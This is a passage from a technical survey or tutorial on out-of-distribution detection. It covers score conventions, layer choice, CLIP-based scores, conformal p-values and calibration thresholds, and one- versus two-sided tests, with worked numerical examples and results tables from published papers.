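Suppose the average maximum logit is 4 and the average residual has length 2, so *α* is 2. An ordinary cat image has logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a residual of length 2. Its virtual logit is 4, and the imaginary class has a probability of 48%. An image of an unfamiliar object with the same three logits but a residual of length 3 has a virtual logit of 6, and the imaginary class has a probability of 87%. ViM therefore separates the two inputs, even though every output-based score is the same for both.

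ViM gives the same ranking as the negated energy minus the virtual logit, which is 0.07 for the cat and −1.93 for the object, so it is effectively the energy score with a penalty for unusual features. An unfamiliar input's logits can be large enough to outweigh the penalty, and an unfamiliar input whose features lie within the principal subspace has no residual to penalise.

### Making high mean good fit

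A left-tailed test rejects low scores, so a higher score must mean a better fit. Distances, entropy and energy increase as the fit gets worse, and multiplying them by −1 corrects this. In the example with two features, the squared distances of 2.25 and 16 become scores of −2.25 and −16, so the more unusual input has the lower score. Without the minus sign, the test would reject the inputs closest to the class means and keep those farthest away.

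Not all published formulas follow this convention. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) leaves the Mahalanobis distance positive. *ViM* defines its score as the probability of the imaginary class, which is high for unfamiliar inputs, while *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* negates the same quantity.

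The sign of the score is easy to get wrong. Gao and colleagues define their score as −log[exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)] but then accept inputs whose score is above the threshold. Under that formula the cat scores −4.07 and the bicycle 0.93, so the test would reject the cat first. The error is presumably in the written formula and not in the experiments. A quick way to check the sign is to score some held-out familiar inputs and some plainly unsuitable ones, such as random noise, and see which group scores higher.

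### Which layer to use

A distance can use the features from any layer of a network. The dog example suggests avoiding layers that keep only the information the known classes require. Lee and colleagues develop this into a rule for object detectors.

Their main detector, Faster R-CNN, starts with a backbone, a general image network with several stages. A feature pyramid then prepares the features for objects of different sizes, and two further layers process each box before the detector computes its logits. Lee and colleagues place the "task boundary" just before the feature pyramid, because everything after it serves only to find and name the known classes. Those later layers need not preserve what makes a giraffe different from a horse. Early layers are also unsuitable, because they describe local patterns such as edges rather than whole objects. The rule is therefore to use the deepest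 layer before the boundary.

They tested it by computing the same kind of Mahalanobis distance at each layer and comparing every box only with familiar boxes of similar size and position. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over two sources of unfamiliar objects, for detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) and BDD100K (driving scenes).

| Layer of Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
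|---|---|---|
| Backbone, earliest stage tested | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| Backbone, next stage | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Backbone, next stage | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| Backbone, last stage | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| Feature pyramid | 0.823 | not tested |
| First layer after the pyramid | 0.602 | 0.882 |
| Second layer after the pyramid | 0.650 | 0.866 |
| Logits | 0.769 | 0.841 |

The AUROC rises up to the last stage of the backbone and falls after it, as the rule predicts. This result depends on comparing each box only with boxes of similar size and position. When Lee and colleagues compared each box with all the others on PASCAL-VOC, the logits did slightly better than the last backbone stage (0.780 against 0.742).

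The later layers may still hold the information, however, despite the results in the table. On PASCAL-VOC, the AUROC rises from 0.650 at the second layer after the pyramid to 0.769 at the logits. The detector computes the logits from that layer, so the layer must have contained the evidence, and a distance over all its features must have diluted it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss research on neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to squeeze each class's features towards a single point. In that research, a simple classifier trained on a layer's features detected unfamiliar inputs better when the layer had collapsed more. Such a classifier can concentrate on a few useful directions, whereas a distance uses all of them.

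The best layer also depends on what is unfamiliar about the input. Anthony and Kamnitsas studied skin photographs that contained a ruler, using networks trained on photographs without one. A ruler is a pattern of fine lines, and previous work had found that early layers were best for detecting it, so they computed the Mahalanobis score there. That finding gives little reason to expect an early layer to be best for detecting an unfamiliar object such as a giraffe. A detector meant to catch both could use several layers, but it would then need a way to combine their scores.

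### Scores from another model

The score can come from a model other than the classifier that makes the predictions. Galil and colleagues allow an unrelated model, and much recent work uses large models trained on far broader data.

One such model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to turn a picture and its description into similar vectors. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, compares a picture's vector with the vectors for the names of the known classes. It divides each cosine similarity by a constant *τ*, applies softmax, and takes the largest probability as the confidence score. MCM needs the class names but no training pictures.

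Softmax can again give a high score to a picture that fits none of the known names. Suppose a picture of a bicycle has cosines of 0.20 with "cat" and 0.17 with both "dog" and "horse". With *τ* = 0.01, the score is 91%, although none of the names fits well. NegLabel addresses this by adding names that do not belong to the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) explains that NegLabel takes these from a large collection of words, picking those whose vectors are unlike the vectors of the known names. The score is then the total softmax probability of the known names. If "bicycle" is among the added names and has a cosine of 0.28 with the picture, the score falls to about 0.04%. The improvement depends on the added names including one that fits the picture.

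Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) object to using a word's vector to represent a class of pictures in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*. They prove that the best vector for representing a class is a combination of picture vectors, while a word's vector may have a part that no such combination can produce. This result is weaker when there are many varied pictures, because their combinations can then produce any vector and the guaranteed gap shrinks to zero. A word's vector may still represent the class poorly, but only experiments can show whether it does.

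Their method starts from the words and adjusts the class vectors as unlabelled inputs arrive, using NegLabel to guess which inputs are familiar. The same photograph can therefore score differently on Monday and Friday, so a threshold based on Monday's scores may change the hypothesis test's false-alarm rate by Friday.

Self-supervised models learn from images without captions or class labels, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several large vision models without further training and found that a nearest-neighbour score worked best on features from DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four unfamiliar datasets. This fits the argument about layers, because features adapted to a list of classes may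 lose information that distinguishes everything else.

Distances can also be measured between parts of images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that divides an image into patches and finds the distance from each patch's DINOv2 features to those of the nearest patch in a few normal images. The method averages the largest 1% of these distances, so a small scratch can raise the score even if the rest of the image looks normal.

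Barkley and colleagues do without class labels by fitting one mean and one covariance matrix to the features of all familiar inputs. They compared this Mahalanobis score with a more elaborate one based on a small diffusion model, using features from DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3. On a difficult image benchmark, the average AUROCs of the two scores differed by 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 model they tested and by only 0.005 with the largest. This suggests that the formula matters less when the features are good, though they compared only two scores.

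Scores from a separate model, unlike those computed from the deployed classifier, do not depend on that classifier. CLIP compares a picture with a list of names, and DINOv2 compares it with a set of reference pictures. If a company replaces its classifier for cats, dogs and horses with a worse one, these scores stay the same. They can help detect a bicycle that the classifier's own features confuse with a cat, but they provide no direct evidence that the classifier is about to mislabel an ordinary cat. The distinction disappears when the same model performs the task and supplies the score. Barkley and colleagues propose this for language models, using features the model has already computed from the user's prompt, and the system can reject the prompt before the model starts to answer.

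## From score to rejection: setting the threshold

A score only ranks inputs, so the designer still has to choose a threshold for rejection. This takes a calibration set, meaning familiar inputs that the classifier did not see in training. The designer computes the score of each one and sets the threshold at the α-quantile, the point that a share α of the scores do not exceed. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. The detector rejects every new input that scores at or below it.

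Geng and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest value with at least a fraction α of the calibration scores at or below it. If α times the number of scores isn't a whole number, it is rounded up. With 110 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the product is 5.5, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score.

As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, this procedure needs no unfamiliar inputs, but balancing false alarms against missed detections would.

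Many papers describe the same rule by the share of in-distribution inputs it accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN score, uses the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The detector rejects the other 5%, so this is a test with α = 0.05.

### The same rule as a p-value

Dadalto and colleagues estimate an input's p-value as the share of calibration scores at or below the input's score. If 12 of 1,000 calibration scores are that low, the estimate is 1.2%.

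Rejecting when this estimate is at most 5% gives almost exactly the same decisions as the threshold. An input that scores at or below the 50th lowest calibration score has at most 50 scores at or below its own (barring ties), so its estimated p-value is at most 5%. Conversely, an estimate of at most 5% means the input scores below the 51st lowest. The two rules can disagree only about an input whose score falls between the 50th and the 51st, and this gap shrinks as the calibration set grows. Xue, He and colleagues (2022) give essentially this argument in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*. They also mention that a detector needs to store only one number to apply a threshold, but all the calibration scores to compute p-values.

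Suppose, for example, that the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 5% of familiar inputs score below −1.645, so that is the 5% threshold. The test rejects an input with a score of −2 (p-value 2.3%) and keeps one with a score of −1 (p-value 15.9%). At the 1% level, the threshold would be −2.326.

Real confidence scores rarely follow a normal distribution, but an increasing transformation can make any continuous score normal on in-distribution inputs. The transformation preserves the order of the inputs, so the test's decisions stay the same.

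### Why the conformal p-value adds one

The estimated p-value can be too low when the calibration set is small. With only 10 calibration inputs, a new familiar input has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lower than all of them. Its estimated p-value is then zero, so the test rejects it at any level. As a result, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them at least 9.1% of the time.

The conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new input along with the calibration inputs:

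*p(s)* = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below *s*) / (*n* + 1).

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) use this form for scores that are low when an input is unusual. The form relies on the assumption that a familiar new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that all orderings of these inputs are equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not for the frames of a video shot at dusk, because later frames are darker.

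The correction works because, when the new score is sorted with the *n* calibration scores, a familiar input is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places, provided there are no ties. Its place, counting from the lowest, is one more than the number of calibration scores below it. The conformal p-value is this place divided by *n* + 1, so it is equally likely to be any of 1/(*n* + 1), 2/(*n* + 1), …, 1. The chance that it is at most α is α(*n* + 1) rounded down to a whole number, then divided by *n* + 1, which is never more than α.

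With 10 calibration inputs, the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A 5% test therefore never rejects, so it stays within its false-alarm limit but detects no out-of-distribution inputs.

Ties raise the p-value, because the formula counts a tied calibration score as evidence that the input is ordinary. The guarantee still holds, but the test can lose a lot of power if the score takes only a few values. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal thresholds to language-model classifiers that decide whether to allow an action. With GPT-4o as the scorer and a 1% level, breaking ties at random raised the power from 56.4% to 80.0%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, which would be hard to explain to someone whose action was blocked.

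The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, because calibration limits only the false-alarm rate. A detector that gave every input a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but its power would be no higher than 5%.

### How small a p-value can be

With *n* calibration inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), and larger values increase in steps of the same size. A test at level α can therefore reject an input only if 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. This requires at least 19 calibration inputs for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

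The steps can also make a test stricter than intended. With 198 calibration inputs and α = 0.01, only an input that scores below all of them has a low enough p-value, so the false-alarm rate averages 0.5%. With 199, the test rejects any input that scores below the second lowest calibration score, and the average rises to 1%.

Very small p-values matter most to someone who screens many inputs at once and wants to limit the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes two ways to get them from limited data. The first is to divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the detector ten times, and score each part with the version that did not use it. This uses every input for both fitting and calibration, but the guarantees are weaker than with a separate calibration set, and fitting a large network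 ten times takes a lot of compute. The second is to draw a smooth curve through the calibration scores and read the p-value off it. This can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but it loses the finite-sample guarantee, because the far end of the curve depends on the smoothing method and hardly at all on data.

### The false-alarm rate with one calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, but most designers use one calibration set for every input. If that set contains too few low scores, the threshold is too high, and the detector raises too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use.

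The conformal test rejects inputs that score below the ℓ-th lowest of the *n* calibration scores, where ℓ is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. Its false-alarm rate on future inputs is the true p-value of that score. If the calibration scores are continuous and independent, their true p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is then the ℓ-th smallest of *n* uniform random numbers, so how far it can stray is given by a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ.

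The table below gives the rates for α = 5%. Its last column lists the thresholds in the bell-curve model, where the correct threshold is −1.645.

| Calibration inputs | Distribution of the rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Rate in the middle 90% of sets | Threshold in those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(5, 96) | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% | −2.06 to −1.35 |
| 1,000 | Beta(50, 951) | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% | −1.76 to −1.54 |
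| 10,000 | Beta(500, 9501) | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | −1.68 to −1.61 |

If the detector receives 100,000 familiar inputs a day, a rate of 8.9% means 8,900 false alarms instead of the 5,000 the designer expected. Using a thousand calibration inputs makes an error this large very unlikely.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this prediction on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers with over 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, computed p-values from each set, and measured how often the p-values of the remaining images were at most 10%. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had nearly the parameters the theory predicts.

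Lower levels need larger calibration sets. Bates and colleagues show that the spread of the rate, relative to its mean, is roughly proportional to 1/√(*n*α). The product *n*α is about the number of calibration scores below the threshold, so when 50 scores fall below it, the relative spread is about 14% at any level. Getting 50 scores below the threshold takes about 1,000 inputs at the 5% level, 5,000 at 1% and 50,000 at 0.1%.

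*ConformalGuard* recommends at least 1,000 calibration examples for a 1% level, because with 100 the average false rejection rate was below the target but the rate for a single calibration set could exceed it. A thousand seems a modest requirement, since the threshold then depends on only the ten lowest scores. Under the Beta distribution, the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for the middle 90% of calibration sets of that size.

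Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the Beta result needs independent inputs, although exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee. For example, if 20 known scores are shuffled, with 19 used for calibration and the last one tested at the 5% level, the test rejects one time in 20 over many shuffles. But the 19 calibration scores determine which score is left, so for a given calibration set the rejection is either certain or impossible.

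### Guarding against an unlucky calibration set

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a threshold at the 50th lowest score, about 48% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 5%. A designer who needs more assurance can use a lower threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain how to choose one from the Beta distribution so that the rate stays within its limit with a chosen probability. To keep the rate at or below 5% in at least 90% of calibration sets, the detector should reject inputs that score below the 41st lowest score. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 4.1%, and the test loses some power.

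The guarantee for that threshold holds at only one significance level, which the designer must fix in advance. Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values that are valid at all levels simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the chance that a familiar input's adjusted p-value is at most *t* does not exceed *t*, for every *t* between 0 and 1.

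The construction uses limits *b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ that are high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the *i*th smallest of *n* uniform random numbers is at most *b*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*. The method replaces a conformal p-value of *i*/(*n* + 1) with *b*ᵢ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged.

This works because the true p-values of the sorted calibration scores behave like the sorted uniform numbers. An input with a conformal p-value of *i*/(*n* + 1) scores below the *i*-th lowest calibration score, so its true p-value is lower than that score's. If the limits hold, that score's true p-value is at most *b*ᵢ, so the adjusted p-value is never lower than the input's true one. The limits fail for a share δ of calibration sets.

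Several lists of limits meet the requirement. Bates and colleagues favour one from a generalisation of the Simes inequality, a result in multiple testing, because it raises the smallest p-values relatively little. With *n* = 1,000 and δ = 10%, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. A simpler list adds about 0.039 to every p-value (up to a maximum of 1). This raises the smallest to about 0.04, so a 5% test could reject only inputs that score below the 11th lowest calibration score.

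At the 5% level, the Simes adjustment rejects inputs that score below the 33rd lowest calibration score. In the bell-curve model, this moves the threshold from −1.645 to about −1.84. A designer who will use only one level gets more power by setting the threshold at the 41st lowest score. The adjusted p-values are worth the lost power when the level may change later or when another procedure will take the p-values as input. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), for example, combines several scores and still guarantees a false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set in use.

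Novello and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to benchmark results. They replace the measured false-alarm rates with upper limits that hold with 99% probability and recompute the AUROC. On OpenOOD, a large image benchmark, this lowers most methods' AUROC by 1 to 2 points, although the detectors still rank inputs as before. Published methods often differ by a fraction of a point, so some of the rankings between methods could be due to chance in which examples the test set contains.

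### Calibrating on the wrong inputs

No adjustment of this kind helps if the calibration inputs differ systematically from the familiar inputs the detector will receive. Calibrating on the training data is the easiest way to make this mistake. A network tends to give its training inputs higher scores than fresh inputs from the same source, because it has adapted to them. If training inputs score 0.5 higher on average in the bell-curve model, the threshold computed from them is −1.145, and the test rejects 12.6% of fresh familiar inputs instead of 5%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves more generally that p-values are too small when fresh familiar inputs look more unusual than the reference inputs.

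Dadalto and colleagues allow calibration on either training or validation data. Using training data can cause extra false alarms, though not always many. Lee and colleagues took their reference boxes from images used to train the object detector, then measured the effect on separate familiar images. For levels up to 10%, the excess false alarms this could cause were at most 5.2 percentage points in any group of boxes, and the difference was statistically significant in only 2 of 31 groups. This is reassuring for their detector, but they needed held-out data to establish it.

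A calibration set can also lose its independence if a designer tries several scores on it and keeps the one that looks best, because the chosen score has then adapted to the calibration inputs. Hennhöfer and colleagues require the scoring rule to stay fixed across calibration and new inputs. They warn that several detectors in a popular software library break this condition because they don't score inputs with a fixed function after training. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) changes its model throughout training, so it computes the final calibration scores only after freezing the model.

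Even a fresh calibration set can differ from the inputs in deployment. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs show cats, dogs and horses by day and 10% show them at night. Daytime scores follow a standard normal distribution, and night-time scores follow the same distribution shifted down by 1. The 5% threshold for this mixture is −1.84. If half of the deployment photographs are taken at night, this threshold rejects 11.7% of all deployment photographs, although every animal belongs to a known class.

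Hennhöfer and colleagues describe how to correct for this kind of covariate shift by weighting each calibration score by the frequency of such inputs in deployment divided by their frequency in the calibration set. Here a night photograph gets a weight of 50%/10% = 5 and a daytime photograph gets 50%/90% = 0.56. The weighted 5% threshold is −2.34, which brings the overall rate back to 5%.

With correct weights, the guarantee for a single test holds again. The designer usually has to estimate the weights, though, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are. A few calibration inputs with very large weights can also make the threshold unstable. If the calibration set contains no night photographs, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

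### Separate thresholds for unlike groups

Even with the right mixture, a single threshold can reject some groups far more often than others. In the calibration mixture of day and night photographs, the threshold of −1.84 rejects 5% overall, but 3.3% of the daytime photographs and 20% of the night-time ones. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the same problem for classes. Some classes receive lower scores than others, so a change in class frequencies alone changes the overall false-alarm rate. In one experiment with simulated label shift, the rate changed by only about 1 percentage point, but familiar inputs usually make up most of the data, so even that can mean many extra false alarms.

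Calibrating each group separately solves this problem. In the example, daytime photographs get a threshold of −1.645 and night-time ones −2.645, so each group has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The overall rate then stays at 5% whatever the proportions of the groups. The conformal guarantee also holds within each group if a familiar input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs from its group.

Separate thresholds can also increase power, as an artificial example from Lee and colleagues shows. The score is a distance, so high values are unusual. Half of an object detector's boxes are small and half are large. The distances of familiar objects average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. For unfamiliar objects, both averages are 2 higher.

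A single threshold of about 11.3 keeps 95% of familiar boxes overall, but it rejects 10% of the small ones and practically none of the large ones. It detects 76% of the unfamiliar objects in small boxes and none in large boxes, or 38% overall. Separate thresholds of 11.645 for small boxes and 1.645 for large boxes reject 5% of the familiar boxes and detect 64% of the unfamiliar objects at each size.

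Ranking each box only against boxes of its own size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92. When a familiar and an unfamiliar box have the same size, the unfamiliar one is farther out 92% of the time. But in half of all pairs the sizes differ. The small box is then always farther out, yet it is the unfamiliar one in only half of those pairs. Averaging 0.92 and 0.50 gives the original 0.71, so the whole gain comes from no longer comparing boxes of different sizes.

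Lee and colleagues found the same effect with a real object detector. The table shows the range of false-alarm rates across groups of boxes at a nominal level of 5%, and the power averaged over two sources of unfamiliar objects. The boxes are grouped by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image.

| Reference boxes | False alarms, PASCAL-VOC | Power, PASCAL-VOC | False alarms, BDD100K | Power, BDD100K |
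|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.05% to 20.1% | 20% | 0.0% to 36.6% | 61% |
| Same size | 2.5% to 6.3% | 59% | 3.4% to 36.2% | 81% |
| Same size and edge contact | 0.8% to 7.4% | 59% | 2.6% to 5.3% | 78% |

Grouping by size nearly tripled the power on the everyday photographs of PASCAL-VOC. On the driving scenes of BDD100K, grouping by size alone left one group with a false-alarm rate of 36.2%, which a designer looking only at the overall rate would have missed. Grouping by edge contact as well fixed this but lowered power by 3 points.

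Groups must be defined by something the detector has when an input arrives, such as box size or the predicted class, but not the true class. Each group also needs enough calibration inputs. Dividing 1,000 inputs equally among ten groups leaves 100 in each, which raises the standard deviation of each group's false-alarm rate from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

This limits how finely a designer can divide the data. Hardly any two photographs share the same value of a continuous property such as exact brightness, so a group for each value would have no calibration inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a related result for conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible answers instead of a rejection. They show that a method that guarantees its error rate at every value of a continuous property, whatever the distribution, must give answers as uninformative as ones that ignore the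 data. Designers therefore have to use a few broad groups, such as day and night, and the false-alarm rate may still vary within them.

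## Why only low scores count as evidence

A confidence score rises with how well an input fits a known class, so an unusually low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, while an unusually high score suggests an especially clear example of a known class. This is the usual reason for putting the whole 5% of false alarms at the low end.

The same test becomes right-tailed if it uses the anomaly score −*s(x)*, and this right-tailed form is the one Haroush and colleagues use. In the bell-curve model, where familiar scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 5% threshold moves from −1.645 to 1.645, and each input's p-value stays the same.

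Whether the test is called left-tailed or right-tailed depends only on how the designer defines the score. The test relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs fit worse than familiar ones, which can be false.

### When the left tail is the best choice

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 lemma identifies the most powerful test when each hypothesis specifies a single distribution. Let *f*₀ be the density of the score on in-distribution inputs and *f*₁ its density on inputs from one out-of-distribution source. No test based on the score has more power than the one that rejects when *f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*) is above a constant *k*, unless it has a higher false-alarm rate.

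The notes from Stanford give a version of this proof for discrete data. For any set of rejected scores, the power minus *k* times the false-alarm rate is the sum of *f*₁ − *k f*₀ over that set. This sum is largest when the set contains exactly the scores where *f*₁ − *k f*₀ is positive, which means the ratio is above *k*. Another set with the same or a lower false-alarm rate can't have more power, because its sum would then exceed this maximum.

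Suppose that the ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ falls as the score rises. Then the ratio is above *k* exactly when the score is below some threshold γ, so the most powerful test is left-tailed. Since γ depends only on the level and the null distribution, the same test is most powerful against every out-of-distribution source with a falling ratio. A designer can therefore use it without knowing which of these sources the inputs will come from.

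In the bell-curve model, suppose anomaly scores have mean −3 and standard deviation 1. The ratio of the anomaly density to the in-distribution density at score *s* is then exp(−3*s* − 4.5), which falls as *s* rises. The ratio is about 4.5 at a score of −2 and about 1 in 36,000 at +2, so rejecting scores near +2 would cause false alarms and catch almost no anomalies. The 5% left-tailed test catches 91% of these anomalies, and no other 5% test on this score catches more.

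For a source centred at +1, the ratio is exp(*s* − 0.5), which rises with the score. The left-tailed test rejects only 0.4% of inputs from this source, compared with 5% of familiar inputs. The best test for this source is right-tailed, but it catches only 26% of them.

The ratio can also change direction as the score increases. If the unfamiliar scores are more spread out than the familiar ones, both very low and very high scores are evidence against the null, and if they are more concentrated, scores in the middle are. The table gives the power of three 5% tests in the bell-curve model.

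| Unfamiliar scores (mean, standard deviation) | Left-tailed | Two-sided | Right-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 1 | 91% | 85% | almost 0% |
| −1, 1 | 26% | 17% | 0.4% |
| +1, 1 | 0.4% | 17% | 26% |
| −1, 2 | 37% | 39% | 9% |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the most powerful test rejects scores below about −1.73 or above about 2.40 and detects 40% of out-of-distribution samples. The left-tailed test detects only 3 percentage points fewer, so a moderate violation of the condition may not matter much. All three tests are nearly useless against the concentrated source in the last row. The best test would reject the scores closest to 0, but nobody would choose it without knowing about this source in advance.

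### What a two-sided test costs

A two-sided 5% test rejects scores below −1.96 or above 1.96. Haroush and colleagues compute its p-value by doubling the smaller of the left-tailed and right-tailed p-values. For the 764 g loaf, doubling 3.6% gives 7.2%, which is above 5%, so the loaf passed the two-sided test.

Testing in both directions requires this doubling, which lowers power against the anomaly centred at −3 from 91% to 85%. The two-sided test also raises power against the source centred at +1 from 0.4% to 17%. If these are the only two kinds of unfamiliar input, the two-sided test catches more of them overall when the high-scoring kind makes up more than about 27% of the total.

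The false-alarm rate can be split unequally between the two ends. A designer who allows a 4% false-alarm rate at the low end and 1% at the high end catches 89% of the anomalies and about 10% of the high-scoring inputs. That seems a reasonable compromise when high scores are a possible but less likely sign of trouble.

A two-sided test rejects the familiar inputs with the highest scores, which for a good confidence score are the ones the classifier is most likely to get right. But it can also reject unfamiliar inputs with high scores, which may cause confident mistakes that no ordinary confidence threshold would stop. If such mistakes are dangerous enough, preventing a few of them may be worth losing some familiar inputs. However, a score with a ceiling, such as the maximum softmax probability, may leave little room for an upper threshold because many familiar inputs already score close to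 1.

Two-sided tests make most sense for statistics with no natural direction. Haroush and colleagues compute a number from each channel of a network. A channel is a grid of feature values that respond to one kind of pattern. An unfamiliar image may produce too much or too little of that pattern, so they use two-sided p-values for the channels. They then combine the evidence into a single statistic and apply a right-tailed test to it.

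### Confident predictions on bobcats

In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert found unfamiliar classes that score higher than familiar ones. They tested five networks trained on ImageNet on photographs from another collection, Animals with Attributes 2, choosing ten animal classes that the networks had not trained on. The networks were more confident overall on the bobcats than on familiar photographs.

Sun and Lampert tested batches of 1,000 images by their average confidence, with a false-alarm target of 1%. The one-sided test raised an alarm when the average was below a threshold, which they set by drawing many batches from familiar images. The symmetric test also had an upper threshold and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on each side. The table shows how often each test detected the unfamiliar batches, averaged over the five networks.

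| Source of the batch | One-sided | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Bobcat | 0% | 100% |
| Seal | 0% | 100% |
| Sheep | 0% | 80% |
| Blue whale | 0% | 43% |
| Bat, dolphin, giraffe, horse, rat or walrus | 100% | 100% |
| All ten classes mixed | 99% | 97% |

The symmetric test has a stricter lower threshold than the one-sided test, so its extra detections must come from batches with unusually high averages. Bobcats were therefore not the only class to produce such batches. In the mixed batches, the low-scoring classes outweighed the high-scoring ones, so reporting only the mixed result would have hidden four complete failures. The symmetric test lost only 2 points on the mixture, which is small compared with its gains on the separate classes.

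The bobcats may be less foreign to these networks than the experiment suggests. ImageNet has a class for lynxes, and a bobcat is a kind of lynx, so some of the confident predictions could have been reasonable. Sun and Lampert still count the batch as a change because they want to detect any change in the distribution of inputs. A designer who only wants to stop wrong labels might prefer to keep these images.

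The 100% figure also depends on the batch size. Averaging 1,000 scores removes most of the variation between individual images, so even a modest rise in confidence is easy to detect. A two-sided test on one bobcat image can't average out that variation, as the 17% power against the source centred at +1 illustrates.

### Typicality tests

High scores became a well-known problem with deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of the inputs. Many of these models can compute an input's likelihood, meaning its probability or density under the learned distribution. Likelihood can fail as a confidence score, even though it seems ideal for the purpose. For example, Glow, a generative model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, gives higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to its own training images. A left-tailed test on the likelihood therefore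 tends to reject CIFAR-10 images rather than SVHN images.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the difference between the most likely inputs and the typical ones. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 75 heads that the result is almost certain to be one of them. These sequences form the typical set, which excludes the all-heads sequence.

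The same thing happens with a bell curve in many dimensions. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each number varied independently around mid-grey with the same bell curve, the all-grey picture would have the highest density. But almost every picture drawn from this distribution would be about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations away from it. The log-likelihood of the all-grey picture would be 39 standard deviations above the average, so a left-tailed test would accept it.

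The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues rejects a batch when its average negative log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average. They set the permitted distance by repeatedly sampling batches from held-out familiar data. For a single input, this is a two-sided test on the log-likelihood. It is also a left-tailed test on the negated distance from the training average, so a designer can keep the left-tailed procedure and change only the score.

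With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. But the test works only if the unfamiliar inputs have a different average likelihood from the familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, it detected only about 20% of batches even with 150 images. PixelCNN, another generative model, was trained on pictures of clothing and gave almost the same likelihoods to pictures of letters. The test detected 1% of 25-image batches of letters, which is lower than its 5% false-alarm rate on clothing.

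*The Signal in the Noise* evaluated the test on single images, using a newer kind of generative model. In the table below, CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the last column is for SITN, the method the paper proposes.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, typicality | AUROC, SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
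| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
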